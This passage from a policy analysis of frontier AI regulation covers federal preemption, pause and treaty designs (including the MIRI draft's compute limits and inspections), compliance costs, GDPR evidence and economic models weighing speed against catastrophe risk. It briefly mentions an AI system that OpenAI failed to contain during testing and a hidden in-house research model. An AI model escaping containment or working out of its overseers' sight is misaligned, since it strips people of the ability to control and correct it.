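Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress declined to pass another version later that year. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. The order told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states that had such laws, and asked other agencies to consider doing the same with their grants.

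The order does not cancel any state law. Gov. Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, said that "an executive order can't block states", and Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology likewise said that only Congress can preempt state laws. The Justice Department can still sue a state, for example by arguing that its law burdens trade between states. That argument looks weak against SB 53. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold there, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. The threat to funding may be more effective, because a state might weaken its law to avoid a long dispute.

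Congress can preempt state law if it can agree on a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, but not those on using them. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal rules. The July FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. By December, none of the three main federal proposals would have overridden stronger state laws.

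A single national rule has advantages, because the dangers cross state lines and only the federal government can combine safety tests with classified information. But state laws should stay in force until their federal replacements begin. If Congress canceled SB 53 on the day it passed a federal law whose duties started 18 months later, an employee in the invented case might have no protected way to report the problem in the meantime.

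### Would development move abroad?

Critics say a national ban or pause only moves AI development to another country. They sometimes mean that American companies would leave, and sometimes that China would catch up.

A company can send model weights abroad in hours, but it would take much longer to move the chips, power supply and hundreds of skilled employees it needs, and those employees would have to be willing to emigrate. The US government can also restrict exports of the chips, as S. 4214 would. Renting computing abroad is easier than moving it, but the government has begun to treat remote use as a loophole. On November 16, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Congress could also extend domestic prohibitions to American companies'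 work abroad.

The argument is stronger when applied to China. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that, of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, the United States had about 75% and China about 15%. The American lead in models is smaller. Epoch found that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. In September 2026 Trump said the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

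These estimates make a long unilateral pause hard to defend on competitive grounds. If the US leads by seven months and China's pace doesn't change, a two-year American pause would leave China 17 months ahead. If the US leads by 18 months, as Trump estimates, the same pause would leave China six months ahead.

China's developers would probably slow down during a pause, though, because they learn from American models, including by training on their outputs, and would have nothing newer to copy. If this halved their speed, they would need 14 months instead of seven to catch up. Having fewer chips would also slow them once they reached the frontier. The United States might therefore lose little of its lead in a short pause, provided it also kept its models from being stolen. But nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on American progress, so there is reason to doubt the confident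 forecasts on both sides.

The argument about China also applies much less to some kinds of law than to others. A duty to report incidents or admit inspectors might delay a model by days or weeks, which would not erase a seven-month lead. Critics' own numbers therefore don't support rejecting all regulation because of China, as critics of a ban sometimes do.

### Acting alone, conditionally or together

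A unilateral law takes effect whatever other countries do. S. 5493 and the British bill would both work this way. The advantages are speed and independence from foreign governments, but the country that acts bears the disadvantages of restraint alone if its rivals continue.

A conditional law takes effect only when another country acts. Congress could pass a pause now and start it once the president certified that China had adopted a similar one and that American inspectors could check it. The Constitution allows this. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president impose tariffs after finding that another country was treating American goods unfairly. A conditional pause would show China what the United States was prepared to do, and the United States would give up nothing in advance. But each country might wait for the other to act first, or a president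 who opposed the pause could refuse to certify that the conditions had been met.

A treaty binds every country that joins and can include common inspections. It is the best answer to the China argument but also the hardest to obtain. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and each country then needs domestic laws to apply it to private companies. For example, Congress passed an act in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American businesses. A country without a working AI regulator could not meet its treaty obligations, so domestic enforcement helps prepare for a treaty, even one that takes years.

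### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. It goes well beyond the compute cap that Miotti proposed in 2023. Under the MIRI proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people could keep using existing AI.

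| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Illegal, except for narrow uses such as medicine that the coalition permits |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed methods |
| Below 10^22 operations | Free of controls |

The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and less than the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. Companies could add at most 10^23 operations of further training to existing models.

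The limits depend on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, move it to a declared site and register it. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would initially need continuous physical access to the declared sites, because today's chips cannot securely report how they are being used. Inspectors could also demand access to places they suspected.

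The cluster limit supports the training limit. Sixteen H100 chips at full speed do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second:

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

Performing 10^24 operations would take a hundred times as long, or about two years. A cheat with one small hidden cluster would therefore progress very slowly, although one who linked many clusters could go faster.

Better algorithms would gradually defeat these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need:

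10^26 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24

That is almost down to the legal limit, so the draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Governments would check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think these checks are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the draft, adds that the choice of inspectors affects political support and the risk of leaking secrets, but that countries would not trust each other to police themselves.

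A council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both would have to agree on any new policy, and either could veto a decision by the technical staff. In an emergency, the staff's director could tighten the limits immediately, but would need the council's approval to keep them tighter for more than 30 days. This arrangement reflects the two countries' power, but a diplomatic quarrel over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could leave the coalition unable to adapt. The draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

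Members would first answer violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Disabling another country's data center could start a war, especially if the evidence was uncertain. Scher and colleagues also concede that their plan would give up the American lead, expose some secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that racing to build superintelligence would be riskier, but a reader who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% instead of 10% could reasonably disagree.

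The draft is also out of date, because it limits training on the basis that the most dangerous models did not yet exist in 2025. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could do much of AI research itself, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. In the hypothetical case, that model already exists, and the training limits would not stop the company from using it. The check on researchers would also become weaker, because inspectors would learn little from interviewing copies of a model instead of human scientists. A treaty written now would need controls on large-scale use from the start, and inspectors would have to see far more of what companies do.

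The Soviet weapons program is a reason to insist on inspections, but no inspection system would find everything. The realistic aim is to keep a secret project slow and small enough that other countries can discover it in time.

### What governments wanted in late 2026

None of the three governments supported a treaty of this kind. Trump told reporters after his September summit with President Xi Jinping that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He had written the same month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

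His administration was still willing to talk to China. In its account of the summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

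The planned US-China AI incident channel depends on domestic law, because a government can't warn its rival about an accident that its own developers have hidden from it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share.

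China is publicly more open to international regulation than the United States, which has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on November 19 that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, which could set international rules, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. But Xi has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers, and China has an interest in rules that slow the United States, which is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. An American offer that included inspections would test how serious China is about regulation.

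Britain wants an international agreement but has not endorsed a ban or a pause. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that humans must always retain control of AI. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which had found "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times).

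Burnham hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

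The aims do not limit computing or how fast AI improves, which may make them easier for Washington to accept. If governments turned them into law, they would still matter in the invented case, because the developer has told nobody about its project and no independent expert has checked it. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the 2027 summit to act.

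## What would each kind of law cost in lost or delayed benefits?

Laws on frontier AI can have four drawbacks. Developers pay for paperwork and tests. Their customers may get useful products later. Some research may never begin, because it has become illegal or too risky to fund. And large companies may gain market power if smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

Paperwork is the easiest cost to measure and probably the least important. A team of 20 specialists at $400,000 each would cost a developer $8 million a year. Delay can cost far more. Suppose a new model would be worth $20 billion a year more to its users than the model it replaces. A 60-day review would cost them:

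$20 billion × 60/365 ≈ $3.3 billion

That is about 400 times the cost of the specialists. The review would still be worthwhile if it cut the probability of a $5 trillion catastrophe by more than about 0.07 percentage points.

| Design | Paperwork and testing | Delay of products | Research never begun | Market power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Low | Permanent for banned systems | Highest | Owners of the best legal models never face a better one |
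| Pause | Low | As long as the pause lasts | Some, if investors expect an extension | Companies already ahead keep their products on sale |
| Approval | High | Weeks or months for each model | Some | Favors companies that can fund an application |
| Disclosure | Low | Almost none | Little | Small if the law exempts small companies |
| Duty of care and liability | Moderate, plus lawyers and insurance | The developer decides | Some, especially on models for open release | Depends on whether the law requires insurance |

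### Who would pay

The $8 million team would cost 0.016% of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion, and 16% for one that takes in $50 million. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Its compute threshold of 10^26 operations also leaves out nearly all universities, because a training run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour.

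The exemption may not last. The California Legislature warned in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation. If distillation keeps making small models more capable, legislators will have to choose between leaving dangerous models unregulated and regulating the companies least able to afford compliance.

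S. 5493, the Sanders-Casar bill, would affect far more people. Its pause would start at 10^25 operations, or about $14 million of computing at the same price, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Its ban on possessing a system with a precursor trait could also cover a graduate student who downloads a model that can hack, even if the student only wants to learn how to stop it. An exemption for approved safety research would reduce this burden, but someone would have to decide which laboratories qualified.

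Developers that publish their model weights can't shut down other people's copies, see how people use them or repair a fault later. An approval law would therefore probably require more evidence from them before release, and strict liability for foreseeable misuse would be hard on them because they can't detect it. Start-ups and universities would lose too, because they use published models to avoid paying a large developer for access and to study how models work inside. The EU AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

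Liability can even favor small companies, because a start-up with few assets has little to lose from a huge judgment, while a richer competitor could lose far more. Compulsory insurance would reverse this advantage, since the start-up would have to insure against harm it could never pay for on its own.

A freeze on data centers would spread its costs most widely. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) argues that S. 4214, the moratorium bill, would harm Americans instead of protecting them. If demand for AI kept growing but the supply of computing did not, prices would rise. Hospitals, universities and start-ups that rent computing would then pay more to the companies that own data centers.

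### What the official estimates cover

Official figures mostly measure what a law costs the government. California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed ballot measure creating a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover this cost. The office said companies might also change their research or investment in California, but it considered this effect uncertain and did not quantify it.

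According to a fiscal analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature, the state's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $2.5 million on contractors, staff and planning for a report on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, but could not provide a breakdown. This is a cost to the state, not an estimate of what developers pay to comply. If the state funds CalCompute, it could lower costs for academics and small companies by giving them access to hardware.

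SB 53 should cost developers less than SB 1047 would have, because it omits yearly outside audits and several other strict duties, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. Large developers were already writing safety frameworks, so they would have paid part of the remaining cost anyway.

SB 53's first year offers only weak evidence about the law's effect on innovation. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in late 2026 as before the law took effect, which is hard to reconcile with a large slowdown. But Anthropic might have moved even faster without the law, and one company's progress is little evidence of whether the law kept start-ups from opening. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report their compliance costs, and adding that requirement would be an easy improvement.

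### What Europe's data protection law did

Critics of AI regulation often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Several researchers have found that it imposed substantial costs.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after GDPR took effect. It estimated that, relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by about 18% and the average amount raised per deal by about 40%. The comparison removes changes that affected both regions equally, but not the effect of any European downturn that started at the same time. It also covers only the first few months, when investors were still unsure how strictly regulators would enforce the law.

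*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, so the public may have lost little when they disappeared. The fall in new apps is more worrying because nobody can know in advance which ones will succeed. The researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce app use, and the benefit people get from apps, by about a third.

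*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) provides some evidence on market power too. It tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% and were more likely to drop small ones. Market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers.

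These percentages do not apply to a law on frontier AI. GDPR covers almost every organization that handles Europeans' personal data, even one-person app businesses, whereas SB 53's main duties cover only a few very large companies. GDPR is a better guide to the possible effects of S. 5493 if courts read "deceiving humans" broadly, because thousands of small companies would need legal advice about ordinary chatbots. The studies also measure GDPR's costs but not the value of the privacy people gained, so they can't show whether it was a mistake.

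### Do safety rules increase trust and use?

Supporters of regulation reply that people will use AI more if they trust it. The argument makes economic sense when customers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one. A hospital that can't test models itself may refuse to buy any, but it might buy one that had passed a credible inspection.

Surveys support the first half of this argument. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne led the study with KPMG, an accounting firm that sells advice on AI. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% thought regulation was necessary. But 66% said they used AI regularly, so many people evidently use it without trusting it. People's stated views on regulation are a poor guide to whether a new law would change their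 behavior.

The evidence from GDPR is discouraging. Its preamble presents trust as a way to help the digital economy grow, but whatever trust the law created did not prevent the fall in app use that Janßen and colleagues estimated. Trust may matter more in medicine or banking, where mistakes can do serious harm and buyers are cautious, than in free apps.

A more convincing version of the argument is that a disaster would destroy trust. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its own nuclear plants. A frontier AI catastrophe could similarly lead voters to demand a ban on harmless uses. A law that prevented such a catastrophe would keep the industry from losing customers, even if it attracted no new ones.

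### The case that a ban would sacrifice too much

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank whose funders include large technology companies, responded to the Sanders-Casar proposal on September 3, the day the sponsors announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He said that AI's benefits were already tangible while many of the worst risks remained speculative, and that a ban would give China a strategic advantage.

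Castro was responding to the broader definition that Sanders and Casar published on September 3. The bill they introduced later that month defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams. Under that definition, doctors, programmers and scientists could probably keep the tools they now use, so most of the tangible benefits Castro describes would survive. The ban would remove only the benefits of systems that don't exist yet, and those benefits are as speculative as the risks he discounts.

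This is a good defense of a narrow ban but not of the whole bill, because the bill's list of precursor traits appears to cover current models too, as Reason argues.

A narrow ban could also forfeit very large benefits. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the bill, said in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". A permanent ban gives up the first possibility to avoid the second. Current AI and specialized scientific models might eventually deliver many of the same cures, but perhaps decades later.

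Castro wants safety work to continue alongside development and says that government and developers already devote substantial resources to it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, provides a way to judge that claim. If Americans value avoiding a death at about $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them. Spread over 20 years, this could justify spending about 5% of national income a year, if the spending worked. In most of the scenarios he considers, at least 1% a year is justified even without counting the benefits to future generations. For the United States, 1% is roughly $300 billion, while CAISI, the government's testing center, gets about $10 million.

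### Three models of speed and safety

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much delay is worth accepting. Their results range from several decades to almost none.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In the main example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it would arrive after 20 years on average. It would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries using the technology could not switch back.

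In this model, the estimated chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The best policy in the model is therefore to adopt the technology in the safest industries first and expand slowly. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, but almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%, because a more capable technology would also do more damage in a disaster. If the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

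In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They suggest taxes that differ by industry, or a temporary ban in the most dangerous ones. This is a stronger argument for limiting where people use AI than for pausing its training, because the technology in the model keeps improving while society waits. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how little it uses the technology. If people learn mainly through use, some early experiments would be worthwhile.

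Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies extinction instead of ordinary damage. His first model asks how long to run an AI that raises living standards by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He invented both numbers to illustrate the trade-off. Society should continue as long as:

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. An American today consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, or about six times as much. Jones's example assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. The expected loss each year is then 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 years of consumption, which is less than the gain of 0.10, so running the AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, the ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption rises,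 and they should stop running the AI when it reaches ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

The best time to stop depends on how much people enjoy extra wealth. If each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, society should stop after 40 years, when people would be 55 times richer but there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone had died. If satisfaction instead approaches a ceiling, society should stop after about four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start.

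In a second model, Jones considers a single gamble and assumes that satisfaction has a ceiling. In that model, a risk of about 5% is acceptable if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves death rates through medical advances, a 29% risk is acceptable, because longer lives partly make up for the lives put at risk.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, relies almost entirely on that medical benefit. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped to popularize the idea that superintelligence could cause extinction, counts only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect 1,400. With x as the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy if:

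(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk, because waiting can make the launch safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Under his formula, the best wait is then about eight months, which lowers the risk to 18.6%. Waiting another year would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but roughly the same share of people would die during that year when a launch could have saved them. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is about nine years.

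| Model | Main benefit | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Faster economic growth | Society, with later benefits worth less | 40 to 60 years to full adoption |
| Jones, second model | Higher incomes, with or without longer lives | Present and future people, with later benefits worth less | Acceptable risk of about 5%, or 29% if death rates halve |
| Bostrom | Much longer lives | People alive today | Waits of a few years at most in many cases |

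The assumption about medicine explains much of the gap. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would cure aging has little reason to accept Bostrom's numbers. People also differ in what they stand to lose from waiting. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Jones finds that poor people should accept more risk than rich people.

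Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk in Jones's models moves toward zero, because extinction would prevent so many lives. But if AI also halves death rates, every later generation gains from it, and in one of his examples the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Many people would reject that conclusion because they think extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths. Neither Jones's models nor Bostrom's treat it that way. By Bostrom's simplest test, a technology certain to kill 97% of people would be worth launching if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Häggström calls the push for speed he sees in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

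Bostrom's practical advice is more moderate than the 97% figure suggests. He wants developers to reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Researchers would learn most during that pause because they could test the actual system. He also warns that a government pause could become permanent or produce safety paperwork without reducing the real danger.

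A late pause would give up fewer benefits than an early ban, but it requires a developer to contain a finished and possibly dangerous system while people test it. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain a much weaker system during testing.

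## Which design copes best with uncertainty about the risk?

Serious people put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from almost nothing to well over 10%, and no experiment can settle the question beforehand. A legislature therefore needs a law that works reasonably well whoever is right. Lawyers and economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly for pollution and industrial accidents.

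### Rules beforehand or damages afterwards

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four factors that determine whether safety rules work better than lawsuits brought after an accident: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Developers' knowledge of their own risks is a reason to favor liability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that developers have more and earlier information than regulators, and that some of what their staff know is hard to pass on even if the law makes them share it. A regulator that can't tell which companies are riskier has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safe ones and too lax for the dangerous ones. Under liability, each company can fit its precautions to its own risk.

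That advantage mostly disappears when the harm is catastrophic. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumed that a company facing liability minimizes:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, q the chance that victims sue, h the harm and y the company's assets. If sued, the company pays h or y, whichever is smaller. A developer with $300 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued therefore acts as though the harm were $150 billion, whether its model could do $1 trillion of harm or $10 trillion. Liability gives it no reason to take more care against the larger disaster, even if it knows how large that disaster would be.

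Developers' limited ability to pay therefore favors rules over liability. Trout reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in studies of environmental damage. Rules are also better when victims may not sue because the harm is spread over many people or hard to trace. Both would be true of a pathogen that someone designed with help from several models. In theory a court can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that if victims sue only half the time, doubling the damages restores the incentive to take care. But this doesn't work if the developer can't pay even the original damages.

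Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts examine a company's conduct only after it has hurt someone. Shavell (2012) treats this as an inherent advantage of negligence over regulation. The saving matters little for frontier AI, because there are only about five leading developers to regulate. Employing 250 specialists to oversee them, at a total of $100 million a year, would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by two in 100,000.

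Shavell concluded in 1984 that liability suits typical accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. In his model, it is often best to use both. The regulator sets a minimum safety standard, and the threat of damages pushes riskier companies above it, so the minimum can be lower than it would be without liability. Liability adds nothing if the threat is too weak to push any company above the minimum.

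For frontier AI, this suggests using liability for accidents that a developer could pay for, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and rules for catastrophes. It doesn't settle which rules to choose, because a ban, a pause and an approval requirement all apply before any harm occurs.

### When an exact rule is worth writing

Exact rules take more work to write than general standards but less work to apply, and *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases its comparison on this difference. A legislature or agency has to investigate a problem before it can write a good rule. If it sets a standard such as "reasonable care" instead, it leaves that investigation to companies and courts, which may have to repeat it in every case. A rule is therefore worth more when people will apply it often.

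Suppose it costs $20 million to develop an exact rule for sealing off test environments and $1 million to write a general standard. Each time a developer runs a test, it spends $5,000 checking the rule or $100,000 working out what the standard requires. The rule pays for itself after:

$19 million ÷ $95,000 = 200 tests

Large developers could reach that number within weeks. Decisions to release a frontier model are much rarer. If the whole industry made 20 a year and the costs were the same, a detailed rule on releases would take ten years to pay for itself and would be out of date long before then.

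Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule they can easily check than a standard whose meaning is settled only after they have acted. Settling it after a catastrophe is nearly useless. An approval law can avoid this problem by having an official apply a general standard to each model before its release. This approach suits rare and dangerous decisions, while exact rules suit routine ones such as containing tests, keeping logs and reporting incidents.

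### Precaution and its own risks

Supporters of strict AI laws often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its weak form is that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger. Few people object to that, but it gives no guidance on how much to do. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely.

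In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein rejects the strong form of the principle as "literally paralyzing", because every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing. The strong principle would forbid a developer to release a model that might help a terrorist. It would also forbid a regulator to block the same model, since hospitals might have used it to find a cure or defend themselves against hackers. People who think the principle gives a clear answer are usually considering only one of these risks.

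This is a good objection to the slogan but a weak one to precaution against very large harms. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do against terrorism. His later *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes two narrower principles. The first is that governments should take special precautions against worst-case outcomes. The second is that they should also buy an "option" to prevent a harm later if it would be irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or large it is. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives.

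A small example shows what the option is worth. Suppose a new system would bring $10 trillion of benefits if it is safe and do $500 trillion of damage if it is not, and there is a 1.5% chance that it is not. Launching it now is worth, on average:

0.985 × $10 trillion − 0.015 × $500 trillion = $2.35 trillion

The launch looks worthwhile. But suppose that a one-year wait would cost $1 trillion and reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous. The developer would then launch only a safe one:

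0.985 × $10 trillion − $1 trillion = $8.85 trillion

Waiting a year is worth $6.5 trillion more than launching immediately, even though an immediate launch was a good bet. If nobody learns anything during the year, however, waiting loses $1 trillion. With these figures and no false alarms, waiting is worthwhile only if the research has at least a 13% chance of detecting a dangerous system. The length of a pause therefore matters less than what people do during it. A freeze on data centers, for example, has little option value unless somebody uses the time to study the danger.

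### What a pause would have to prevent

A similar sum can test a whole pause. All the figures here are invented. A pause costs $2 trillion, the catastrophe would cost $500 trillion (roughly four years of world output), and the pause removes half the risk. It pays if the probability of catastrophe without it is more than:

$2 trillion ÷ (0.5 × $500 trillion) = 0.8%

| Case | Cost of the law | Size of the catastrophe | Share of risk removed | The law pays if the risk exceeds |
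|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $2 trillion | $500 trillion | 50% | 0.8% |
| More expensive pause | $10 trillion | $500 trillion | 50% | 4% |
| Smaller catastrophe | $2 trillion | $50 trillion | 50% | 8% |
| Less effective pause | $2 trillion | $500 trillion | 10% | 4% |
| All three changes | $10 trillion | $50 trillion | 10% | It never pays |
| Inspections instead of a pause | $20 billion | $500 trillion | 5% | 0.08% |

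Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% should support the inspections and oppose the pause. Between the two, the pause is the better choice above a risk of about 0.9%. The inspections are worthwhile across a much wider range of risk estimates, which is valuable when estimates differ this much, but they would leave 95% of the risk in place if the pessimists were right.

Disagreement among experts does not justify ignoring the higher estimates. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 10%. A legislator who gives the second expert just over 7% of the weight gets an average of 0.8%, enough for the pause to break even. Averaging can be abused, since anyone who gives a high enough number will dominate the result. Legislators therefore need to scrutinize the pause as closely as the danger, including the chance that the pause makes things worse.

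A moratorium could shift work to a less careful developer, perhaps in China. Jim Mitre, who directs research on global risks at the think tank RAND, warns in its *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a country that raced ahead during a moratorium might even turn the technology into a weapon.

If a rival that is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe takes over a quarter of the work the pause stopped, half of the safety gain disappears and the break-even probability doubles to 1.6%. If the rival takes over half of the work, the entire gain disappears and no probability is high enough to justify the pause. Beyond that point the pause adds to the danger, so the case against the pause gets stronger as the probability of catastrophe rises.

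The effect of a pause depends on how much AI development would move abroad, which a shortage of chips would limit. A conditional or joint pause therefore looks better than a unilateral one, unless the pausing country can also protect its models and limit its rival's hardware.

Some people object to this kind of calculation altogether. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies a government may consider, and that leaders should consider their own citizens' advantage only when choosing among the rest. That would stop a president from accepting a chance of human extinction to gain a lead over China. But if restraint also carries some catastrophic risk, a government would still have to estimate probabilities to decide which risks are too large to accept.

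### Laws that change as knowledge grows

A legislature can design a law to adapt to new evidence about the risk by giving it an expiry date, letting an agency update its thresholds, attaching duties to test results or granting emergency powers.

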